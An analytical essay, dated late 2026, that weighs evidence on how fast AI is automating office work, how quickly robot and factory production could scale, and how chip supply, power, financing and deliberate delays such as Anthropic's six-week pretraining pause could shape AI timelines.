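If AI had already taken over much office work, output per hour would have jumped. Even under Jones and Tonetti's cautious assumptions, AI that did all cognitive work would raise total output by nearly a fifth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is near the bottom of its range over the past two years and close to the long-run average of 1.9 per cent.

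The figure doesn't rule out a modest effect. At the end of 2025, people used AI for 5.7 per cent of work tasks. If AI cut the time those tasks took by a quarter, it saved 1.4 per cent of all working time. Over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that would add about half a percentage point a year to growth in output per hour, which economists could easily miss among the usual fluctuations.

Call centres are a better place to look, because the work consists of conversations and companies have recordings of millions of them, so most of Reed's missing data exists here. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 98 per cent on a simulated test of telephone-company customer service, with another AI playing the customer. Yet Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call centre employment is only 5.3 per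 cent below its December 2023 peak. At that rate, about 2 per cent a year, losing half the jobs would take 35 years.

The decline ended more than a decade of growth, and it began in rich countries as AI chatbots spread. But the timing alone doesn't show whether the cause was AI, ordinary cost-cutting or companies moving the work abroad. The Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025. The employment figures also don't show how many more people call centres would have hired without AI.

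Young workers may show an effect earlier, since a company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used the payroll records of millions of American workers. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. The estimate accounts for problems that affect a whole company, such as falling sales, but it can't fully rule out other causes that hit beginners in certain jobs hardest. For example, technology companies may have hired too many young programmers during the pandemic.

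In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects on either larger than about 1 per cent, and workers who used chatbots reported saving only about 3 per cent of their time. Their study covers the average worker, not just beginners, so this result and the earlier one for beginners could both be right. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026.

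Layoff announcements are more recent but less reliable. American companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people every month, so this is about 1 per cent of the six-month total. Companies in financial trouble may prefer to blame AI for job cuts, as Narayanan and Kapoor found, and the count leaves out companies that stop recruiting graduates.

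Surveys of AI use are better at measuring how many people have adopted it than how much work it does. In 2025, 40 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work, but that figure includes people who only occasionally ask a chatbot a question. Office work has changed gradually even at OpenAI. By April 2026, more than 85 per cent of its staff used its Codex agent every week. Its finance team used Codex to review 24,771 tax forms and finished this yearly task two weeks sooner than the year before, but Codex did not replace the team.

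### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent. That period runs from May 2026 to May 2030. It has begun without any sign of losses on that scale, but more than three years remain.

The American payroll study comes closest to measuring what Amodei predicted. If the relative decline it found continued at the same pace, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations would be about a third lower by the spring of 2030. That is less than the half he predicted, and it covers only the most exposed jobs. For his forecast to come true, the decline would have to speed up considerably and spread to more occupations.

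Employers have a reason to move faster because AI could save them money. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour of debugging cost $50 to $100 when a software engineer did it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 could do it. Since then, AI's success rate on the RLI's freelance projects has risen sixteenfold. If AI becomes reliable enough that nobody has to check its work, employers could cut beginners' jobs quickly, because beginners tend to get the simplest and best-specified tasks. But call centres already have plentiful data and cheap AI that scores well on tests, and they have lost only about one job in twenty.

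## From office work to factories, robots and construction

A company can automate its call centre with AI rented from somebody else's data centre, but to automate its warehouse it also needs robots, which somebody has to build. Forecasts of the automation of physical work therefore depend on how fast industry can make machines as well as on how capable AI becomes.

Few people have modelled this transition in detail. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* calls for engineering studies that assume plenty of AI labour, but identifies only one public example, by Damon Binder. Binder trained as a physicist and works at the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

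### The industrial explosion

Forethought calls this stage the industrial explosion. Robots and factories build more robots and factories, so physical output can grow as fast as the machines can copy themselves. *When will AI transform the physical world?* (Davidson and MacAskill, 2026) divides it into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by telling someone with no training how to wire a control cabinet. The second phase uses "autonomous replicators", which are robots and automated factories that can together produce more of themselves without human labour. In the third, atomically precise manufacturing, machines build products atom by atom. This phase is much more speculative than the other two.

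Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that improving software takes new ideas, which get harder to find, while a factory can be copied without any. They discuss doubling times as short as a week. Davidson and his colleague Hadshar estimated in 2025 that an economy using today's methods could double its output in about a year, and Binder later reached a similar figure with a more detailed analysis.

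### Whether an office AI could run a robot

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also do physical work, because some remote jobs already require real-time control and a good sense of how objects move. He thinks the hardware has been adequate for decades, but that industry lacked a cheap and competent controller. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a simple two-pronged hook.

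AI is beginning to fill that gap. Binder points out that language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Other models, trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers.

Hands with several fingers are harder to control. In Google DeepMind's own tests of its Gemini Robotics 2 model, a humanoid removed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts but installed one in only 36 per cent, and it tied a rubbish bag in 44 per cent (Humanoid.guide, *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*). A factory robot that succeeded 96 per cent of the time would still need somebody nearby, because it would fail about 20 times in a shift of 500 parts.

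Getting from 96 per cent to the reliability a factory needs takes real-world testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a company needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure. One robot making an attempt every minute would take three weeks, while a thousand robots would take half an hour. Large fleets help much less with problems that take years to appear, such as whether a gearbox still works after three years of heavy lifting.

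### From thousands of robots to a billion

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots have been shipped. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives estimates of 19,100, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Counterpoint also counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). For all of 2025, Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's figure of over 13,000, while *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates 16,000. Makers have therefore shipped roughly 60,000 humanoids in the past two years.

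It takes about four doublings to go from 60,000 robots to a million, and ten more to reach a billion, since ten doublings are a 1,024-fold increase.

| Doubling time | 60,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| 1 year | 4 years | 10 years | 14 years |
| 2 years | 8 years | 20 years | 28 years |

Binder counts a robot that works around the clock as about four full-time workers, so a billion capable robots could do more work than everyone now employed. However long each doubling takes, half of the billion would be built during the last one, so an observer might see little change for most of the period.

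According to Denain and Rivière, annual output of humanoids doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025, and the figures for 2026 fit that trend. They don't trust the trend as a guide to future output. Most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, and people buy them mainly for research or marketing. DIGITIMES reports that recent growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and other public places. Factories have used robot arms for decades. Annual sales of these arms are about 570,000 and, at the recent growth rate, take eight years to double.

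### Where a doubling time of one year comes from

Binder starts from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He combines them with data on the buildings and equipment each industry uses and how quickly they wear out. From these he can work out how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to expand a steel mill, and what it takes to make that machinery. He then replaces all human workers with robots and computers and assumes that the economy reinvests everything it produces. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

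A $30,000 robot that did work worth $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. But each additional robot also needs tools, a building, materials and electricity, which take longer to reproduce. Allowing for construction delays and costlier mining, Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that the economy would double in between nine months and 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. If only half of output were reinvested, doubling would take about 20 months.

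The price of $30,000 is reasonable for the machine. AgiBot, the largest maker, took in about $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about $31,000 per robot if all the revenue came from humanoids. But a robot at that price may not be able to do a skilled worker's job. Binder says even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly slow growth, but in his own detailed calculation, with factories keeping their present hours, it lengthens the doubling time from about 1.2 years to just over two. That would add roughly eight years over ten doublings.

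The doubling time could also be shorter. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates four to eight months if producers chose methods suited to cheap robot labour, using only existing or past technology. For example, a 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel, so it is the better design when workers are cheap and machinery is scarce. Binder is fairly sure that automated firms could do without offices and personnel departments, and less sure about the other savings.

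Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The comment is fair, because the calculation assumes that machines can do all the work and that their owners want to keep building, without testing either assumption.

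Binder argues for each assumption separately. He says that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone displaced from the other nineteen tasks could do the remaining one. Those people would have to retrain and move, which could take years. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so that demand would absorb a little over three doublings. Growth beyond that would need another motive, such as rivalry between countries that fear being outproduced.

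### A slow first doubling

Today's economy is poorly set up to reproduce itself because it devotes much of its output to things like restaurant meals and little to machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models how fast the United States could reorganize its economy once AI could do all the work, without reducing anyone's current consumption. In his model, machinery and metal production double within months. Energy output, which he considers the best single measure of the economy's physical size, grows much more slowly because the sector is already large and power stations are expensive to build. If half of output goes to investment and construction takes about half a year, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.

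The robot population in this model starts near zero and passes 20 million in about the fourth year, though that figure leaves out construction delays. Investors would bid against each other for machinery and builders, so prices of physical goods would rise at first, and factories might employ more people than before, which fits the phase in which AI directs human workers.

The result depends little on how many investors believe in it. In a simplified version of the model, an economy that puts 13 per cent of its output into automated industry doubles in about five years, while one that puts in 0.1 per cent doubles in about twelve. The automated part reinvests its own output, so starting small only adds the time it needs for a few extra doublings.

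### Factories and gearboxes

Denain and Rivière estimate what ordinary engineers and managers could achieve if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. A new factory takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or six to nine if rushed, and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant in the West is quicker. Ford took eight to ten months to switch one in Louisville to electric vehicles. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas factory and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the lines, which is a lot for a start-up but small for the car industry.

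Parts are a tighter limit. A gearbox called a reducer converts a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a hip or an elbow. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, so present output would allow at most 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry bought these reducers. Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter imply about 64,000 humanoids a year. Three more doublings at the recent pace would reach the limit in early 2028.

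Reducer makers can expand because they don't need the extreme precision of a chip factory. Denain and Rivière expect at least a fourfold increase by 2030 and think a surge in demand could make it tenfold to thirtyfold. More dexterous hands would use up some of that increase, because Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand. Actuators also contain magnets refined in China, and Europe has almost no refining capacity, as The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* points out.

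People who expect faster growth point to wartime production. The table shows the yearly growth rates that Denain and Rivière collected and the doubling times those rates imply.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during the war | Wartime doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tanks, Second World War | × 2.57 | × 4.47 | 6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | × 1.25 | × 2.8 | 8 months |
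| Soviet tanks, Second World War | × 1.32 | × 1.91 | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | × 1.0 | × 1.7 | 16 months |

Wartime industry doubled its output of complicated machines every six to eight months, with human workers and 1940s technology. But much of this came from converting car factories that already had buildings, tools and trained staff, and a country can convert its car factories only once. American synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, took four years to become an industry despite enormous government spending. The wartime record is therefore good evidence of how fast robot production could double the first few times, but poor evidence of how fast it could double later, such as the tenth time.

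Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If production stayed at 10 million a year, building a billion robots would take a century. Their estimate leaves out the effect of robots helping to build robots, which would matter more with each doubling.

### Minerals, energy and land

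Minerals would limit growth only weakly, at least at first. Depletion matters most for copper. Copper ore was about 2 per cent metal in 1900 and averages about 0.5 per cent today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times today's size would dig ore of about 0.15 per cent, which would take over three times as much mining equipment per ton of metal. But mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Over the first several doublings, costlier metals would lengthen each doubling by only about a week, and industry could replace much of the copper with aluminium.

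Energy is a much stronger limit. Building an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last far longer, but burning it would be catastrophic for the climate. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that switching to electricity from today's solar panels would lengthen the shortest possible doubling time from about seven months to 17, because the power system takes more than a year and a half to produce enough energy to replace itself.

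Binder replies by proposing a different kind of solar panel. Most of the material in today's panels is there to help them survive 25 years outdoors, which is pointless in an economy that doubles every few months. In about ten days, a thin panel built to last one year could generate as much energy as it takes to make the panel, its wiring and its storage. Such a power system could double in 16 days, including the time needed to build factories and the delays in construction. This is an upper limit on growth, not a forecast. The design needs perovskite cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and robots or chips might take much longer to reproduce than panels do.

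Some organisms can copy themselves even faster. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, and fruit flies can double their total mass in a few days. But algae can't generate electricity, hold up a roof or send energy over long distances, so Binder doubts that anything like them could support an economy. Engineered organisms might one day grow useful materials or machines without the long supply chains needed to build robots, but no one has shown how to turn fast-growing cells into something that can do jobs like repairing a crane.

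Land would remain plentiful until quite late in the expansion. A running robot uses about a kilowatt, so a billion of them would need about one terawatt, compared with the 18 terawatts the world uses now. The factories and mines supporting them would need far more. By Binder's figures, solar panels supplying all 18 terawatts would have to double little more than eight times to cover all the land on Earth. If they doubled every year, that would take less than a decade, though people would presumably object well before then.

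### Permission to build

Binder calculates his fastest growth rates by assuming that firms spend no time waiting for permits. He knows governments won't simply allow that, but he argues that refusing would be hard to sustain. A state that bans robot factories would lose them to its neighbour, and in an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival.

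Competition can also push the other way. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds. Chinese companies made more than 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), so the ban would exclude most of the robots the United States could buy soonest. The country may respond by building its own factories, but these take at least twice as long to build there as in China.

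Permits also delay some projects much more than others. A government in a hurry can quickly approve a robot factory on an old industrial site. Mines and power lines are harder to approve because they involve other people's land, and delays to power lines matter because energy is the slowest sector in Binder's model.

### Dates for automated industry

Some of the dates below concern robot production and others the automation of all work, so they are not forecasts of a single event.

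| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A million robots a month | End of 2028 |
| Industry projection in TechNode | 500,000 humanoids a year | 2030 |
| Denain and Rivière | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year, as a plausible outcome | End of 2030, if demand surges at the end of 2027 |
| Omdia, in Fortune | More than a million humanoids a year | Early 2030s |
| GATE, median settings | AI can do all tasks | About 2034 |
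| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Binder | Electricity output doubles | About four years after AI can do all human work |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | Median of 2116 |

To reach the date in *AI 2027*, humanoid production would have to double about every 3.3 months from now until the end of 2028, much faster than American tank production grew in the Second World War. In the scenario, superintelligence runs the effort, but the present supply of reducers, the gearboxes used in robot joints, would limit production to about a twenty-fourth of the target. More cautiously, the German parts maker Schaeffler plans to have only some thousands of humanoids in its own plants by 2032.

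The dates for automated research are much closer together because that work can speed up without new factories. Once AI does most of the research, disagreements about how fast it improves change the date by months or a few years. Physical growth takes many doublings, and a disagreement about the doubling time adds to the gap between forecasts with each one. Two forecasters might both expect a TED-AI and a million working robots in 2030. If one expects robots to double every six months and the other every two years, the first will expect a billion robots in 2035 and the second in 2050.

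Forecasters also have no good trend to extend. If the trend for humanoid robots continued, there would be about 75 million of them by 2031, according to Denain and Rivière. Robot arms do far more useful work than humanoids, but their trend would raise yearly production only from 570,000 to just under a million. There is no measure like METR's time horizons for how much of a builder's or a mechanic's job robots can do.

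The latest dates are also for a much harder milestone, the full automation of every occupation. That includes nurses, singers and babysitters, whom people may prefer to be human. Binder's economy depends on work such as mining, welding and crane driving, and it could grow a thousandfold while parents still hired human babysitters.

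## Chips, power, money and deliberate delays

AI research depends on a large physical industry that makes chips and builds data centres to run them. Forecasts of a fast takeoff assume that this industry will keep growing quickly until AI has automated that research, and that nobody will deliberately slow development.

### How fast computing power is growing

*AI 2027* relies on the growth in computing power projected in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. He expected the leading company's computing power to grow faster, at 3.4-fold a year, because its share of the world total would rise from about 5 per cent to between 15 and 20 per cent.

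Kwa's model, published by METR, assumes growth of 2.6-fold a year until 2029. The rate then falls to twofold in 2030 and declines steadily to 1.25-fold by 2058, which is roughly what the AI Futures Model assumes for the years after 2030.

So far the chip industry has kept up with these assumptions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, slightly more than the 18 million in Dean's forecast. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in the past year. The flow of new chips is growing at a similar rate, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

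| Measure | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| World stock, assumed in *AI 2027* | × 2.25 |
| World capacity, past year | × 2.6 |
| Leading company, assumed in *AI 2027* | × 3.4 |
| Computing power in Kwa's model, until 2029 | × 2.6 |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 to 2025 | × 4 |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | × 3 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | × 4 |

The spending figures come from Josh You, who estimates Anthropic's third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, or almost $40 billion a year. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power. A dollar has usually bought about 30 per cent more computing each year, so fourfold spending would buy about five times as much. But Epoch AI reported in May that tight supply had raised the hourly price of chips by about 30 per cent this year. At that price, fourfold spending buys only three times as much computing, which is still more than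 Kwa assumes.

### Chips and memory

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the chip industry by using a larger share of its output, and they can't do that indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry.

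Dean expected two components to limit chip production until 2027: high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips, and the advanced packaging that connects this memory to the processor. Each year, factories could double their capacity for both, but newer designs are harder to make, so he expected the number of chips to grow only 1.65-fold. Better designs add another factor of 1.35, which gives his overall 2.25.

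Silicon wafers were not yet a constraint, because in 2023 AI chips used at most 3 per cent of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. But AI can take over capacity from other products only once, and Dean expects growth in the number of chips to drop to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If chip designs kept improving at the same rate, computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year, less than the twofold growth in Kwa's model for 2030.

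Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about European AI policy, projects a similar slowdown, with growth falling from 2.2-fold a year today to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Kwa's model reaches 1.25-fold in 2058. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the European forecast measures data centres by the electricity they need, which leaves out growth from more efficient chips. But its total for 2031 already requires nearly half of what the lithography machines could produce, which limits how much higher the true total could be.

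### Power

In Dean's forecast, the leading company needs 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and AI in the United States needs 50, about 3.5 per cent of the country's generating capacity. The country has enough electricity for that, but companies lack data centre sites that already have a large grid connection, permits and electrical equipment.

Anthropic's plans are close to Dean's figure. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives them as 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028, up from 1.4 in 2025. Its power capacity would rise 3.6-fold in 2026, 1.9-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028. When OpenAI tripled its power capacity, its computing power roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more computation per watt. If Anthropic gains as much from new chips, its computing power will grow about 2.5-fold in 2027 and 2.1-fold in 2028. This growth would fall below Kwa's assumption before 2029,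 even if every site opened on time.

Some computing capacity probably won't become available as planned. 龙 reports in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* that local opposition, slow grid connections and parts shortages can delay construction, and that either side can cancel Anthropic's contract for SpaceX's servers with 90 days' notice.

### Money

Lenders have financed data centres long before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was under $9 billion. Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5 per cent interest instead of 5.75. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely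 to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

That is convincing while revenue grows. But a guarantee only moves the risk to Broadcom, which also earns money from AI, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt the borrower and the guarantor at the same time.

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but that computing costs rose to 58 per cent of revenue.

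*Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors it has committed to spend about $448 billion before the end of 2030. That averages about $105 billion a year, compared with annualised revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter. For this spending to stay at 58 per cent of revenue, Anthropic's revenue would need to average about $180 billion a year. This is not a demanding target for a company that has just grown twelvefold, but much of its revenue comes from customers with no long-term contract.

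Those commitments would not pay for fourfold annual growth. At that rate, Anthropic's annualised spending on computing would rise from $40 billion now to $640 billion in the autumn of 2028, more than the total it has so far committed to spend by the end of 2030. The industry as a whole will spend about $1 trillion on chips and data centres in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that once the top laboratories use most of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth would require this sum to more than double each year. Three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8 per cent of today's world output, which only an economy already transformed by AI could afford.

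Computing power would keep growing even if spending grew more slowly. If companies spent the same amount every year from now on and chips kept getting 30 per cent better value each year, the world's stock of computing power would still grow about 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, because the old chips keep working.

### When a slowdown would matter

If AI automates research in 2027, it will do so on chips that companies already have or have ordered, so a slowdown after 2029 comes too late to affect the date. Such a slowdown matters much more for a forecast in the 2030s. The table uses Kwa's near-term rates, with algorithms improving fivefold a year and computing power growing 2.6-fold. It assumes that growth in computing power drops to 1.25-fold a year at the start of 2030, so that computing power takes three years to double instead of nine months.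 The last column assumes that algorithmic progress slows by the same factor. None of the dates includes any speedup from automation.

| Automated research without a slowdown | If algorithms keep their pace | If algorithms slow as much as computing power |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| End of 2030 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2034 |
| End of 2032 | Early 2034 | Late 2042 |
| End of 2035 | Mid-2038 | 2055 |

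Algorithmic progress might slow because researchers test algorithms on the same chips. Kwa gives computing power between 65 and 88 per cent of the weight in research output. This favours the last column, although AI that already did most of the research would make up for some of the missing chips. The large delays in that column may help explain the long tails of two of the three forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in August. Halstead gave a 10 per cent chance that an automated coder would arrive after January 2050, and Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

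Kwa's forecast of superhuman AI researchers before 2036 assumes that three things won't all happen: growth in chips and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better design for the models, and laboratories run out of new ways to turn spending into performance. The evidence on chips and money makes the first fairly likely, but the other two are much harder to predict.

Chip supply would still matter even if AI research were automated early. If better software alone can't keep progress accelerating, a laboratory that automates its research in 2027 may still need many more chips to reach superintelligence. A chip shortage in 2030 would then lengthen the takeoff.

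### Six weeks or two days

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the delay.

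The next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low.

The figures differ because Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep using the current models to run experiments and improve algorithms. If algorithms improve fivefold a year, a run that starts six weeks late uses algorithms that are about 20 per cent more efficient, which recovers some of the lost time. The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would make research 6 per cent faster than the current one does, getting it six weeks later would delay progress by about two and a half days.

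Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. It may be a substantial commercial sacrifice, since Anthropic could lose its place in the race, but it could still have almost no effect on when somebody builds a dangerous system. Another reason the estimate of two to three days could be too low is that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, according to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post.

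Anthropic's other experiment may have more effect. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. These delays add up across models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include a longer wait.

| Measure | Delay to automated research (SAR) | Delay to automated office work (TED-AI) | Delay to superintelligence (ASI) |
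|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 months or more | 126 days |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's medians. His single estimate for waits of 60 to 90 days is a delay to TED-AI of 3.5 to 5 months. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not.

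Lifland wants governments to limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. This would slow experiments, whereas delaying a training run would not.

### AI 2040: Plan A

A delay of years would probably require government action. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes how governments might achieve one. The group calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. Instead, the United States and China agree on a deal that each can verify, and they ban the runaway self-improvement that *AI 2027* describes. They spend the next decade learning to make AI safe and spreading its power widely, while keeping their decisions reversible, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

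Plan A delays superintelligence much more than it delays automation. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. A forecast that AI will take over most jobs within about ten years could therefore come true even if governments carried out the plan.

Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He then wants the United States to try hard to negotiate. If China seems determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits. Both think the American lead over China is short. This is why Lifland wants a deal, since he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years and the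 United States can't wait that long alone.

Neither government would take the other's word for it, so Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make verification central to their proposal for a stricter agreement to halt dangerous advances. Large data centres are fairly easy to find because they use so much power. A hidden group with 100,000 chips would have only about 0.2 per cent of today's world total, but if it could improve its algorithms fivefold a year, after three years it would need only 1/125 as many chips for the same result. A group that small probably couldn't keep up that pace, but an agreement would still have to restrict algorithm research as well as chips. That research is harder to verify because inspectors can't count ideas as they can chips.

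The schedule has also tightened since July. Governments in the scenario have until 2030, but its authors now expect AI to automate AI research in 2027. So far, the United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller measure than letting each other inspect their data centres.
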